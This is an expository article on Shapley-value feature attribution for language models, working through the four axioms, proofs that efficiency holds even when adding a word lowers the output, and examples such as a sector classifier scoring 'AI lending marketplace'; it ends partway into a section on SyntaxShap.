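# Shapley axioms for language model explanations when adding input can lower the output

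## How Shapley values are computed for a language model, and what the four axioms say

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might share the result. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the rule to explain individual predictions. They treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the proceeds, so each input's share is its score. This is one kind of feature attribution, in which every input feature gets a score for its part in an output. With a language model, the features are pieces of the text in the prompt.

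The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only rule satisfying four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, nullity and additivity. Some researchers believe that efficiency fails for language models when adding a word to a prompt lowers the output. Judging that claim requires being clear about what the axioms apply to and which of the three meanings of "monotone" in this literature is intended.

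### From a prompt to a game

An analyst first has to choose the players, which here are features, and a value function v. The function assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, meaning any subset of the features. The full set of features is N and the empty set is ∅.

The players are features of the text, which can be large or small. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) use single words and short phrases from financial news, so "strong" might be one feature and "for this quarter" another. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) also allow tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), whole sentences or concepts. Larger features require less computation because there are fewer of them, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions.

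The value function has to return a single number, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses the probability of one particular next token, and measures, for instance, how much the word "husband" in a sentence raises the probability that the model continues with "wife". Chen and Guo use FinBERT, a language model tuned on financial text, and subtract the probability it assigns to negative sentiment from the probability it assigns to positive sentiment, which gives a score between −1 and 1. Naudot and colleagues let the model answer a partial prompt and measure how similar the answer is to its answer to the full prompt. The same word can matter a lot on one of these measures and hardly at all on another.

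The analyst must still choose how to show a model "only the words in S". The obvious method is to delete the other words, but deletion shifts the positions of later tokens and can change how the text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids it for those reasons. Chen and Guo substitute neutral text, replacing "earnings" with "financial statement" and "strong" with nothing. The result still reads more or less like a sentence, though what counts as neutral is the analyst's judgement.

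A third option is to replace the missing word with a special mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that this removes the word's meaning without giving the model input unlike its training data. The argument is strongest for models trained with the mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one such model and notes that autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time, never learned a signal for a missing word. A blank or padding token is therefore unfamiliar input for them.

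Another option is to leave the word in place but hide it. Language models pass information between positions through attention, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* blocks every other position from attending to the hidden token. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly hides whole passages by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. The paper acknowledges that this only approximates removal, since later passages keep internal representations that the model computed while the hidden passage was still visible.

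Each of these methods defines a different v, and so a different game with its own Shapley values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods and found that three choices define each one: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. The first two choices determine v, and the Shapley value is one way to summarise the results.

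### The formula

Take a feature i and a coalition S that does not contain it. The marginal contribution of i to S is the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of i, written φᵢ(v), is a weighted average of these changes over all such coalitions, where n is the number of features:

φᵢ(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weights look arbitrary until one rewrites the formula in terms of orderings. Let the features join the coalition one at a time, in some order π, and record how much v changes when i arrives. Write P for the set of features that arrived before i. Then

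φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orderings π of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the counting argument that connects the two formulas. The features in a coalition S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining features can come after it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So the features before i are exactly those in S in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orderings, and that fraction is the weight in the first formula. An ordering here is only the sequence in which features join the coalition, and the words keep their places in the sentence throughout.

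Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating v for all 2ⁿ coalitions. For twenty words, that takes more than a million model calls, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about that length. For longer inputs, analysts sample orderings at random and average each word's marginal contribution across them.

The arithmetic is short for two words. The sentences below are from Chen and Guo, and the scores are round numbers invented for the example.

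| Text shown to the model | Coalition | v |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported financial statement. | ∅ | 0.10 |
| The company reported strong financial statement. | {strong} | 0.70 |
| The company reported earnings. | {earnings} | 0.20 |
| The company reported strong earnings. | N | 0.90 |

Adding "strong" first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70, a contribution of 0.60. Adding it second raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.70. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. For "earnings", the two contributions are 0.10 and 0.20, so its Shapley value is 0.15.

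A simpler summary is the leave-one-out score, v(N) − v(N without i), computed by removing one feature at a time from the full text. Here it is 0.70 for "strong" and 0.20 for "earnings". These add up to 0.90, although the two words together raised the model's score by only 0.80.

Shapley values and leave-one-out scores are both attributions, which give every feature a number. Other methods in Covert and colleagues' survey perform feature selection, which returns a subset of features to keep. A good attribution doesn't always show which features to keep. Suppose either of two words in a prompt raises v from 0 to 1 on its own, and adding the other changes nothing. The Shapley value of each is 0.5, a reasonable division of credit. Someone who wants the shortest prompt that still works should keep only one of the words, but the equal scores don't show this. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat using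 Shapley scores for selection as a separate modelling decision.

### The four axioms

An attribution rule φ takes a value function v and returns a score φᵢ(v) for every feature i. The axioms are conditions on the rule that must hold for all value functions v and w on N and all features i and j, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) makes explicit.

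- Efficiency: the sum of φᵢ(v) over all features equals v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Nullity: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S that does not contain i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w), where v + w is the game that gives each coalition S the number v(S) + w(S).

Many statements of efficiency leave out the term v(∅). Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, follow the game theory convention that a coalition with no members is worth zero, so the scores sum to v(N). A language model, however, still produces an output when given an empty prompt, and Naudot and colleagues use that output as the reference point. Subtracting v(∅) from the value of every coalition doesn't change the marginal contributions, so the Shapley values stay the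 same.

In one of Chen and Guo's FinBERT examples, a very positive sentence about a company's results scored 0.94, and its neutral counterpart scored −0.04. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They sum to 0.98, which equals the difference between the two scores, 0.94 − (−0.04), as efficiency requires. Someone who compared the sum with 0.94 alone would wrongly conclude that efficiency had failed.

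Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms. Basteck and Huettner consider it a useful technical property but less compelling as a fairness requirement than the others, and Naudot and colleagues set it aside because they never add two games. To explain why a classifier gives one label a higher probability than another, Chen and Guo attribute the difference between the two probabilities. Additivity is useful in practice here because it guarantees that the result equals the difference between the two labels' separate attributions.

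Shapley's uniqueness theorem states that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Dropping an axiom allows other rules. Without efficiency, for example, the remaining three also allow semivalues, which weight marginal contributions by coalition size in other ways. Basteck and Huettner state the theorem for the unrestricted class of all games and for the narrower class of superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. The unrestricted class includes games where a player can lower a coalition's value. In their example of an advertising campaign, email alone scores −10 because customers take it for spam, but it works well alongside search ads.

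The theorem determines the attribution rule for a given v, but leaves the choice of v open. Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* how much the attributions can depend on that choice. Their toy model recommends every male applicant for a job as a mover, regardless of lifting ability, and all the good lifters in their applicant pool are men. SHAP, as originally defined, fills in missing features with values typical of applicants who share the known ones. For a man who lifts well, it attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting ability. KernelSHAP, a variant that draws the missing values from the whole pool, attributes 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting ability.

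The SHAP result satisfies nullity even though the model never uses lifting. Learning that the applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man, which changes the value of SHAP's value function v. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trace such puzzles to a confusion between the model f and the value function v. The axioms hold for v, but users tend to read them as statements about f. Their proposal, Baseline Shapley, takes every missing feature from one fixed reference input, so a feature the model ignores has no effect on v either. Chen and Guo's neutral replacements apply this method to text.

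### Three meanings of "monotone"

The first meaning is a property of v. A value function is monotone if it never falls when features are added, or formally if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is a subset of T. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs this definition with an axiom that is not one of Shapley's four: if v is monotone, no player gets a negative score. The Shapley value satisfies this axiom because an average of non-negative changes cannot be negative. *Explaining Risks* (2025) gives the version for a single feature, which requires only that feature's contributions to be non-negative. In the FinBERT example, "for this quarter" has a score of −0.02, so adding the phrase must have lowered v for at least one coalition, and that value function was not monotone.

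Strong monotonicity, which the economist H. Peyton Young introduced in 1985, is a condition on the attribution rule that compares one feature across two games. If feature i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). Neither game has to be monotone in the first sense. If a word lowers the output by 0.3 in every coalition of one game and by 0.5 in every coalition of another, it should get a higher score in the first game (−0.3) than in the second (−0.5). Without assuming additivity or nullity, Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) gives a new proof and notes that Young's original result covered the whole class of games.

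The third meaning concerns how the model f responds to the value of one input. A credit model is monotone in income if a higher income never lowers the score. When f never falls as input i increases, the attribution to i should not fall either, a condition Sundararajan and Najmi call demand monotonicity. Words have no natural numerical order, but Chen and Guo observe that some can be ranked by tone. When they replaced "strong" with the milder "stable", the attribution to that word fell from 0.95 to 0.57. A model can be monotone in this sense even if v is not. Suppose a sentiment score always rises with the tone of an adjective, and the adjective in the sentence is "weak". Because "weak" is more negative than a neutral blank, adding it lowers v.

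Three other terms are easily confused with these. "Linear" describes f as a function of numerical inputs. A value function is "additive" if each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. This is a property of a single v, whereas the additivity axiom is a condition on the attribution rule. "Non-monotone" means only that adding a feature lowers v in at least one case.

An additive value function can be non-monotone. Suppose a hotel review scores 0.50 with no features shown, the word "excellent" always adds 0.30, and the word "dirty" always subtracts 0.20. Then v is 0.50 with neither word, 0.80 with "excellent" alone, 0.30 with "dirty" alone, and 0.60 with both. The words don't interact, yet v falls whenever "dirty" is added. The Shapley values are the fixed amounts, 0.30 and −0.20, and their sum of 0.10 equals 0.60 − 0.50.

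A non-linear model can also produce a monotone v. Sarpong and Commey use the non-linear product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero for each. Here v is 0 with no inputs, 0 with either input alone and 1 with both, so adding an input never lowers it. It is non-additive because neither input raises the output without the other. FinBERT's scores are non-additive as well: "earnings" got 0.05 next to "strong" and 0.34 next to "stable", whereas an additive score would have given it the same amount both times. That interaction alone is not evidence that adding a word ever lowered the score.

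The distinction matters because Amara and colleagues argue in an appendix that language models are non-linear, so their value functions are non-monotone, so efficiency fails. Non-linearity does not in general imply non-monotonicity, though language models do often produce non-monotone value functions. The second step is the one that bears on the case for Shapley values, and checking it requires asking which of the four axioms, if any, depends on v being monotone.

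## A sector classifier whose score falls when a word is added

Chen and Guo's paper on financial text includes an example small enough to check by hand. They describe Upstart, a financial technology company, in one sentence: "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace." A language model then estimates how likely the company is to belong to each of six sectors (technology, finance, healthcare, consumer goods, energy and others).

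The model is BART-Large-MNLI, a version of Meta's BART fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another. It can also sort text into categories without further training. A user turns each label into a sentence, such as "This company is in the technology sector", and the model scores how well the company's description supports it.

The two features are the words "AI" and "lending". Chen and Guo use empty text as the baseline for both, so removing a word leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. This gives four versions of the sentence to score.

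| Text shown to the model | Coalition | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is a leading marketplace. | ∅ | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| The company is a leading AI marketplace. | {AI} | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| The company is a leading lending marketplace. | {lending} | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| The company is a leading AI lending marketplace. | N | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Adding "lending" lowers the technology score whether or not "AI" is there, from 0.24 to 0.05 in one case and from 0.82 to 0.56 in the other. The value function is therefore non-monotone. If non-monotonicity broke efficiency, the failure ought to appear here. For technology, the Shapley values are

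φ(AI) = ½ × [(0.82 − 0.24) + (0.56 − 0.05)] = ½ × (0.58 + 0.51) = 0.545

φ(lending) = ½ × [(0.05 − 0.24) + (0.56 − 0.82)] = ½ × (−0.19 − 0.26) = −0.225

They sum to 0.32, which is exactly 0.56 − 0.24. Chen and Guo round them to 0.55 and −0.22, so the printed figures add up to 0.33.

For the finance score, the two words swap roles. "AI" lowers the score by 0.13 without "lending" and by 0.49 with it, so its Shapley value is −0.31. "Lending" raises the score by 0.66 without "AI" and by 0.30 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.48. The two values sum to 0.17, which is the score with both words (0.33) minus the score with neither (0.16).

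An analyst might also want to know why the model scores technology above finance. Subtracting the finance column from the technology column gives a third game, with values 0.08, 0.79, −0.77 and 0.23. Its Shapley values, computed directly, are 0.855 for "AI" and −0.705 for "lending". Subtracting the earlier finance attributions from the technology ones gives the same numbers, since 0.545 − (−0.31) = 0.855 and −0.225 − 0.48 = −0.705. The additivity axiom guarantees this match, even though the technology and finance games are both non-monotone.

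### Why the sum comes out right

Efficiency holds for this sentence as it would for any other. If the features are added in any order i₁, i₂, …, iₙ, the first contributes v({i₁}) − v(∅), the second contributes v({i₁, i₂}) − v({i₁}), and so on, until the last contributes v(N) − v(N without iₙ). In the sum of these contributions, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave v(N) − v(∅).

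This is a telescoping sum, and every ordering gives the same total. The average over all n! orderings therefore equals that total, and that average is the sum of the Shapley values.

In the technology game, if "AI" is added first, it contributes 0.58 and "lending" contributes −0.26. If "lending" is added first, it contributes −0.19 and "AI" contributes 0.51. The score rises above its final value in the first ordering and falls below its starting value in the second, but the contributions sum to 0.32 in both because the starting and final scores are the same.

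The proof doesn't require the contributions to be positive, so the model need not be monotonic. It need not be linear either. "Lending" lowers the technology score by 0.19 in one context and 0.26 in the other, so each word doesn't add a fixed amount, but the sum is still exact. Sarpong and Commey point out that a statement of this kind is a theorem about the attribution method and doesn't depend on the dataset or architecture. Their framework places no structural condition on the model.

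The proof requires v(S) to be one fixed number, because the terms cancel only if the value that ends one step also begins the next. It also requires complete orderings, from ∅ to N. A method that skips some coalitions, or queries a model whose answer to the same prompt varies, needs a separate argument.

The other three axioms are quicker to prove.

- Symmetry: suppose i and j are interchangeable. Take any ordering and swap their positions. If i came first, then j now joins the coalition that i used to join, and makes the same difference to it. If i came second, the coalition it joined was some Q ∪ {j}, and j now joins Q ∪ {i} instead. Those two coalitions have equal value, and both steps end at Q ∪ {i, j}, so the contributions are again equal. Swapping pairs up all the orderings, so the averages match.
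- Nullity: if every marginal contribution of a feature is zero, so is their average.
- Additivity: a feature's marginal contribution in v + w is its contribution in v plus its contribution in w, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

### Does the uniqueness theorem cover such games?

Those proofs show that the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms for any v. Whether it is the only rule that does so depends on the class of games. According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975), the 1953 theorem covered superadditive games, where merging separate coalitions never reduces their total value.

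The technology game falls outside that class. Relative to the baseline sentence, "AI" alone is worth 0.58 and "lending" alone is worth −0.19, for a sum of 0.39, but the two words together are worth only 0.32. The 1953 result alone therefore does not establish that the Shapley value is the only rule for this game.

However, superadditive games need not be monotone. In the hotel review example, merging coalitions leaves their total score unchanged, so the game is superadditive even though adding "dirty" always lowers the score. The original theorem therefore already covered some games in which adding a player lowers the score.

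Dubey proved the theorem for all games. The usual way to see why it extends is to break a game into blocks. For each non-empty group of features T, define a block that is worth some amount c to any coalition containing all of T, and nothing to any other coalition. The axioms leave no choice about how to divide a block:

- Features outside T never change anything, so nullity gives them zero.
- Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores.
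- The scores must sum to c, so efficiency gives each feature in T the amount c/|T|.

This holds whether or not c is positive. Subtracting v(∅) from any value function leaves a function that is a sum of such blocks in exactly one way, so additivity determines the scores for the whole game.

For Upstart's technology score, the blocks are 0.58 for "AI", −0.19 for "lending" and −0.07 for the pair, which sum to 0.32. Splitting the pair's −0.07 equally between the two words gives 0.58 − 0.035 = 0.545 for "AI" and −0.19 − 0.035 = −0.225 for "lending", the same attributions as before.

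A negative block for a pair is not superadditive, so it is excluded if only superadditive games are allowed. The proof still works if we move the negative blocks to the other side of the equation, so that v plus some positive blocks equals a sum of other positive blocks. This step is unnecessary if all games are allowed.

Dubey also found classes of games, including a class of monotone games, where the axioms don't determine a unique rule. A "simple" game is one in which every coalition is worth either 0 or 1, as when an analyst marks a model's answer right or wrong. Shapley's axioms still uniquely determine the Shapley value over all simple games, but not over monotone simple games alone, where Dubey had to change one axiom to restore uniqueness.

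Among simple games, requiring monotonicity weakens the case for Shapley values because it leaves the additivity axiom with nothing to apply to. In a monotone simple game, the full set is worth 1 if any set is. Adding two nonzero games of this kind makes the full set worth 2, so the sum is no longer a simple game. Non-monotone simple games can assign 1 to different sets, so their sum can still be simple.

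Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, later justified the Shapley value in a different way that also covers every game. He represents the game as a set of costly facilities assigned to the players so that the fair division of the cost is obvious, and that division is the Shapley value.

An analyst explaining a single sentence doesn't need a rule for all possible games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the theorem holds even if the axioms are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of v, where a subgame is the same game with only some of the players taking part. For Upstart, the subgames are those in which "AI", "lending" or both are available. The uniqueness argument therefore needs only the four technology scores in the table.

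### How often added text lowers a score

With class probabilities, some non-monotonicity is unavoidable. The six sector probabilities sum to 1 for every version of the sentence, so a word that raises one must lower at least one other. If all six value functions were monotone, none of the probabilities could change. The same is true of a language model's next-token probabilities, which sum to 1 over its vocabulary.

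The six value functions add up to a constant 1, and every word is null in a constant game. By additivity, a word's attributions for the six sectors must therefore sum to zero, which is a useful check. "AI" gets 0.545 for technology and −0.31 for finance, so its attributions for the other four sectors must total −0.235.

By this argument, some class's score must fall, but it may not be the class an analyst wants to explain, which is usually the model's top choice or the correct answer. Several recent papers report measurements relevant to whether added text often lowers the correct answer's score.

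Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put short sentences in front of simple factual prompts and measured how the logit of the correct answer changed. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. In their running example, the prompt is "The capital of Germany is" and the answer is "Berlin".

| Text placed before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
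|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The false statement about Munich lowers the score, as expected. The sentences about computers also lower it, which is more surprising because they are true, are unrelated to Germany and don't suggest another answer. The longer one lowers the score almost as much as the false statement does.

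Logits are useful here because they show that the correct answer's own raw score dropped in these examples. A probability can fall merely because some other token became more likely, as in the argument about sums above. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the effect to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Blocking about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text on four tasks. That result would be hard to explain if the drop were only a quirk of how they measured it. Their logit figures are averages, though, so they don't show on how many prompts the score fell.

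*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports how often a model's answer to a question changed when one word was suppressed. The experiment tested Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The experimenters looked in each question for a word they classed as inert, suppressed it, and compared the model's answers. The final answer changed in 23.0% of these questions, going from wrong to right in 13.5% and from right to wrong in 4.6%.

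Let v be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the 13.5% of questions where suppressing the word fixed the answer, the word's leave-one-out score is −1, so v is non-monotone. The true share of non-monotone questions could be higher, because the experiment tested only one word per question and one coalition per word. But the experimenters chose the words deliberately and included only questions where they found one, so 13.5% isn't an estimate for a random word in a random question.

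Longer additions can also make a correct answer wrong. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) covers labelling the human values, such as security or tradition, that a sentence in a political text expresses. Giving the model the whole document instead of the single sentence changed the set of labels for 52.8% of sentences. Of those, 25% became exactly correct and 18% stopped being correct, so the extra context made a correct answer wrong for roughly one in ten of all sentences. Adding retrieved background knowledge had a similar effect. Among the sentences whose labels changed, 23% became correct and 20% stopped being correct.

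Researchers who study retrieved documents already define a passage's effect so that it can be positive or negative. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines a passage's "contextual log-likelihood gain" as how much it raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. In Shapley terms, this is the passage's marginal contribution when it is added to the question.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), by contrast, reports that negative Shapley values are rare in practice. Its players are the documents behind an AI-written summary, and v is the quality of the summary. The paper treats a negative value as a sign that the search should not have returned that document. Documents that a search engine has picked for relevance are probably less likely to lower v than arbitrary words. Even a document with a positive Shapley value can worsen the summary alongside certain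 others, because the value is an average.

None of these figures is a rate over all the coalitions of an ordinary prompt, the rate one would want for Shapley values. But a single fall makes a value function non-monotone, and falls on this scale make it unwise to assume without checking that a language model's value function is monotone.

### What non-monotonicity does change

The Shapley axioms hold whether or not the game is monotone, but the scores are harder to interpret when it isn't. In a monotone game, no attribution is negative and the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), so each one lies between zero and that total. If the total is positive, each attribution can be read as a share of it. In the technology game, "AI" has an attribution of 0.545 and the total is 0.32, so its share would be 170%, and the share for "lending" would be −70%. These attributions are correct, but they should not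 be presented as shares of a whole.

In a more extreme case from Chen and Guo's paper, BART-Large-MNLI classified a description of the Voleon Group, a hedge fund that relies heavily on machine learning, as 64% technology and only 14% finance. For the finance score, "quantitative investment management" got 0.11, "artificial intelligence and machine learning" got −0.20, and "trading strategies" got 0.06. These sum to −0.03, so the attribution for the AI phrase is more than six times the total. Percentages of the total would be meaningless, but the signed values show that two phrases raised the finance score slightly and the other lowered it by more.

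The signs depend on the model, though, not on the phrases alone. When Chen and Guo put the same text to ChatGPT 5.2, it gave finance 65%. "Quantitative investment management" got 0.36 for finance, and the phrase about AI got −0.01.

The same thing happens with longer features. Chen and Guo asked ChatGPT 5.2 to compare the risks that the shoe company Crocs disclosed in 2021 with those it disclosed in 2020, on a scale from −10 to 10. The average score was 5.33. Five of the six sections of the filing had positive attributions, which sum to 6.03, and the section on the economy had −0.70. Chen and Guo connect the negative figure to the easing of the pandemic. The section on finance and accounting had 2.80, but calling that "53% of the increase" would hide that the positive attributions add up to more than the average score.

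In monotone games, the converse of nullity is also true, so a feature with a score of zero has no effect anywhere. The Shapley value is an average with positive weights, and if no contribution is negative, the average can be zero only when every contribution is zero. Without monotonicity, positive and negative contributions can cancel, so a feature with a score of zero may still affect the output.

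Take two features, a and b, with v(∅) = 0.2, v({a}) = 0.5, v({b}) = 0.6 and v({a, b}) = 0.3. Feature a raises the score by 0.3 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.3 when it comes second:

φ(a) = ½ × [(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.3 − 0.6)] = 0

φ(b) = ½ × [(0.6 − 0.2) + (0.3 − 0.5)] = 0.1

The Shapley values sum to 0.1, which equals 0.3 − 0.2, so efficiency holds. Feature a has a value of zero but is not null, because deleting it from the full text would double the score from 0.3 to 0.6. A Shapley value of zero therefore doesn't mean that a feature can be safely ignored when choosing which features to keep.

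Feature b has a positive score even though removing it from the full text would raise v from 0.3 to 0.5. The score is positive because of how much b raises v when a is absent.

In a monotone game with n features, a feature's leave-one-out score is at most n times its Shapley value, because the feature's contribution when added to the rest of the text has a weight of 1/n in the average and no negative terms can offset it. For example, removing a word with a Shapley value of 0.01 from a twenty-word text can lower the output by at most 0.20. Non-monotone games have no such limit, however small the Shapley value is.

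An analyst can detect the cancellation while keeping the Shapley value by averaging the rises and falls separately. Feature a then gets +0.15 and −0.15, while a truly null feature gets zero for both. This needs no extra model calls, because the exact Shapley value already requires v for every coalition.

### Axioms for words whose effect is predictable

Chen and Guo want attributions to match what a financial expert would expect, for example that a positive word gets a positive score. The four standard axioms don't guarantee this, so they propose more. Each new axiom requires the attribution to reflect how the model treats a word, but only if the model treats it that way in every context. Chen and Guo prove that Baseline Shapley satisfies all the axioms in this table.

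| Axiom | Condition, for every setting of the other features | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual monotonicity | The word scores at least as high as its neutral replacement | Its attribution is zero or more |
| Demand individual monotonicity | One word scores at least as high as another in the same position | The first word's attribution is at least as high |
| Pairwise monotonicity | Showing feature i without j scores at least as high as showing j without i | The attribution of i is at least that of j |
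| First-order monotonic dominance | Adding the word changes model f's output by at least as much as model g's | Its attribution in f is at least that in g |

The proofs all work like the one for nullity. Each attribution, or difference between two attributions, is an average with positive weights, and the condition makes every term in it non-negative.

The FinBERT scores for "strong" and "stable" fit the first two axioms. Chen and Guo add two more about the size of successive steps. Under one, if going from "stable" to "strong" never adds more than going from a blank to "stable", the attributions must show the same diminishing return. They do here, with a first step of 0.57 and a second of 0.38. The other axiom sets the corresponding requirement for steps that grow.

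To illustrate pairwise monotonicity, the paper uses a sentence about Tesla in which "stable" gets an attribution of 0.78, "gross margin" 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04. It takes this to mean that gross margin matters more than earnings for Tesla, and gives business reasons, such as the company's heavy investment depressing its earnings. But the axiom derives the order of the attributions from how the model behaves in every context, not the reverse. A higher attribution for "gross margin" is consistent with the model always favouring it over "earnings", but doesn't prove it.

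The pairwise axiom also concerns signed values. In the Upstart example, Chen and Guo cite it to support the claim that "AI" contributes more in magnitude to the technology score than "lending" does. The claim is true, since the magnitudes are 0.545 and 0.225, but the axiom guarantees only that 0.545 is greater than −0.225. Two features with attributions of 0.1 and −0.6 would also satisfy the axiom, even though the second has the larger magnitude.

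Dominance, which is close to Young's strong monotonicity, compares one word across two models or two outputs of the same model. Chen and Guo score the same sentence about "stable earnings" for Amazon and for Coca-Cola, treating FinBERT with each company's name as a separate model. The sentence scores 0.61 for Amazon and 0.91 for Coca-Cola. "Stable" gets 0.38 for Amazon and 0.52 for Coca-Cola, and "earnings" gets 0.36 and 0.61.

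Chen and Guo say the gap arises because investors value steadiness more in a mature company. The attributions sum to 0.74 for Amazon and 1.13 for Coca-Cola, so by efficiency the neutral sentences must have scored about −0.13 and −0.22. Coca-Cola's attributions are therefore also larger partly because its neutral sentence scored lower.

The Shapley value's guarantees don't cover comparisons between different words in different models, such as whether gross margin matters more to Amazon than earnings do to Tesla. Chen and Guo consider a rule for these comparisons. If adding the first word to model f, with the second word still neutral, always helps at least as much as adding the second word to model g, with the first still neutral, then the first word should get the higher attribution. They show that the Shapley value doesn't obey this rule.

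For example, let f be 0 with neither word and 0.4 with either or both. Let g be 0 with neither word or only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. Adding the first word alone raises f by 0.4, and adding the second alone raises g by only 0.3, so the condition holds. But the Shapley value of the first word in f is ½ × (0.4 + 0) = 0.2, and that of the second in g is ½ × (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.6. Half the weight in each Shapley value is on the word's effect when the other word is already present, and the condition doesn't limit that effect.

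This difficulty does not arise within a single model, because both attributions include the value of the full text, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With two words, the difference between their Shapley values is v({a}) − v({b}). For Upstart's technology score, that is 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77, which equals 0.545 − (−0.225). Even between f and g, the ranking would follow if the first word's effect in f were at least as large as the second word's effect in g, both before and after the other word is added.

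How much these axioms help with a language model depends on how often their conditions hold. In the Upstart example, four scores cover every case, so anyone can check. "AI" raises the technology score in both contexts and "lending" lowers it in both, so the signs of their attributions are guaranteed. In the FinBERT examples, Chen and Guo infer the conditions from the meanings of the words. They expect "strong" to help everywhere because it is a positive word in finance. That is plausible, but they could have checked it with the scores they already had. Their definitions refer to every possible setting of the other words, but their proofs use only the settings that occur in the game, and a game with three features has only four of those for each word.

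The gap matters more in their analysis of company filings. They state that each section on risk must get a non-negative attribution because it describes material risks. This follows only if adding a section never lowers ChatGPT's risk score. A section explaining how well a bank had protected itself against rising interest rates might lower the score, and a negative attribution would then describe the model accurately. All six attributions for Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 filing were positive, from 0.22 to 4.04, but each is an average, so some of the contributions behind it could still have been negative.

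When a word raises the score in some contexts and lowers it in others, the first axiom's condition fails and the sign of the attribution is not guaranteed. In the earlier example, adding feature a raised the score by 0.3 in one context and lowered it by 0.3 in the other. Its Shapley value would be positive if v({a, b}) were slightly higher and negative if v({a, b}) were slightly lower. Some comparisons between words can still hold, since "strong" might contribute more than "stable" in every context even if both sometimes lower the score. Chen and Guo argue that a method which behaves well when the conditions hold deserves more trust when they don't, which is a reasonable hope but has not been proved.

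The conditional axioms also don't favour Shapley values over simpler scores. The leave-one-out score satisfies every axiom in the table, because their conditions cover all contexts, including the single one it uses. It also satisfies symmetry, nullity and additivity. For Upstart's technology score, it gives 0.51 to "AI" and −0.26 to "lending", with the same signs and order as the Shapley values. But these numbers sum to 0.25, while the two words together raised the score by 0.32, so leave-one-out fails efficiency, the only axiom so far that separates the two methods.

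## SyntaxShap: coalitions restricted by a sentence's grammar

Leave-one-out scores don't sum to the total because the method tests each word in a single context. SyntaxShap, the method of Amara and colleagues, tests each word in more contexts, but only alongside words at the same height or higher in the sentence's grammatical structure. Its scores don't sum to the total either. A three-word sentence is enough to trace this failure to the averaging rule, although the paper's appendix attributes it to the language model, whose output can fall when a word is added.

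### How the method scores a word

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies or completes, forming a tree. In "Old dogs often sleep", the verb "sleep" is the root, "dogs" and "often" attach to "sleep", and "old" attaches to "dogs". Amara and colleagues get their trees from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, and number the levels downwards from the root.

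SyntaxShap allows a coalition if it contains every word above some level, any selection of words on that level, and no words below it. For this sentence, it allows six of the sixteen coalitions: the empty set and the five in the table.

| Level | Words | Allowed coalitions that end at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sleep | {sleep} |
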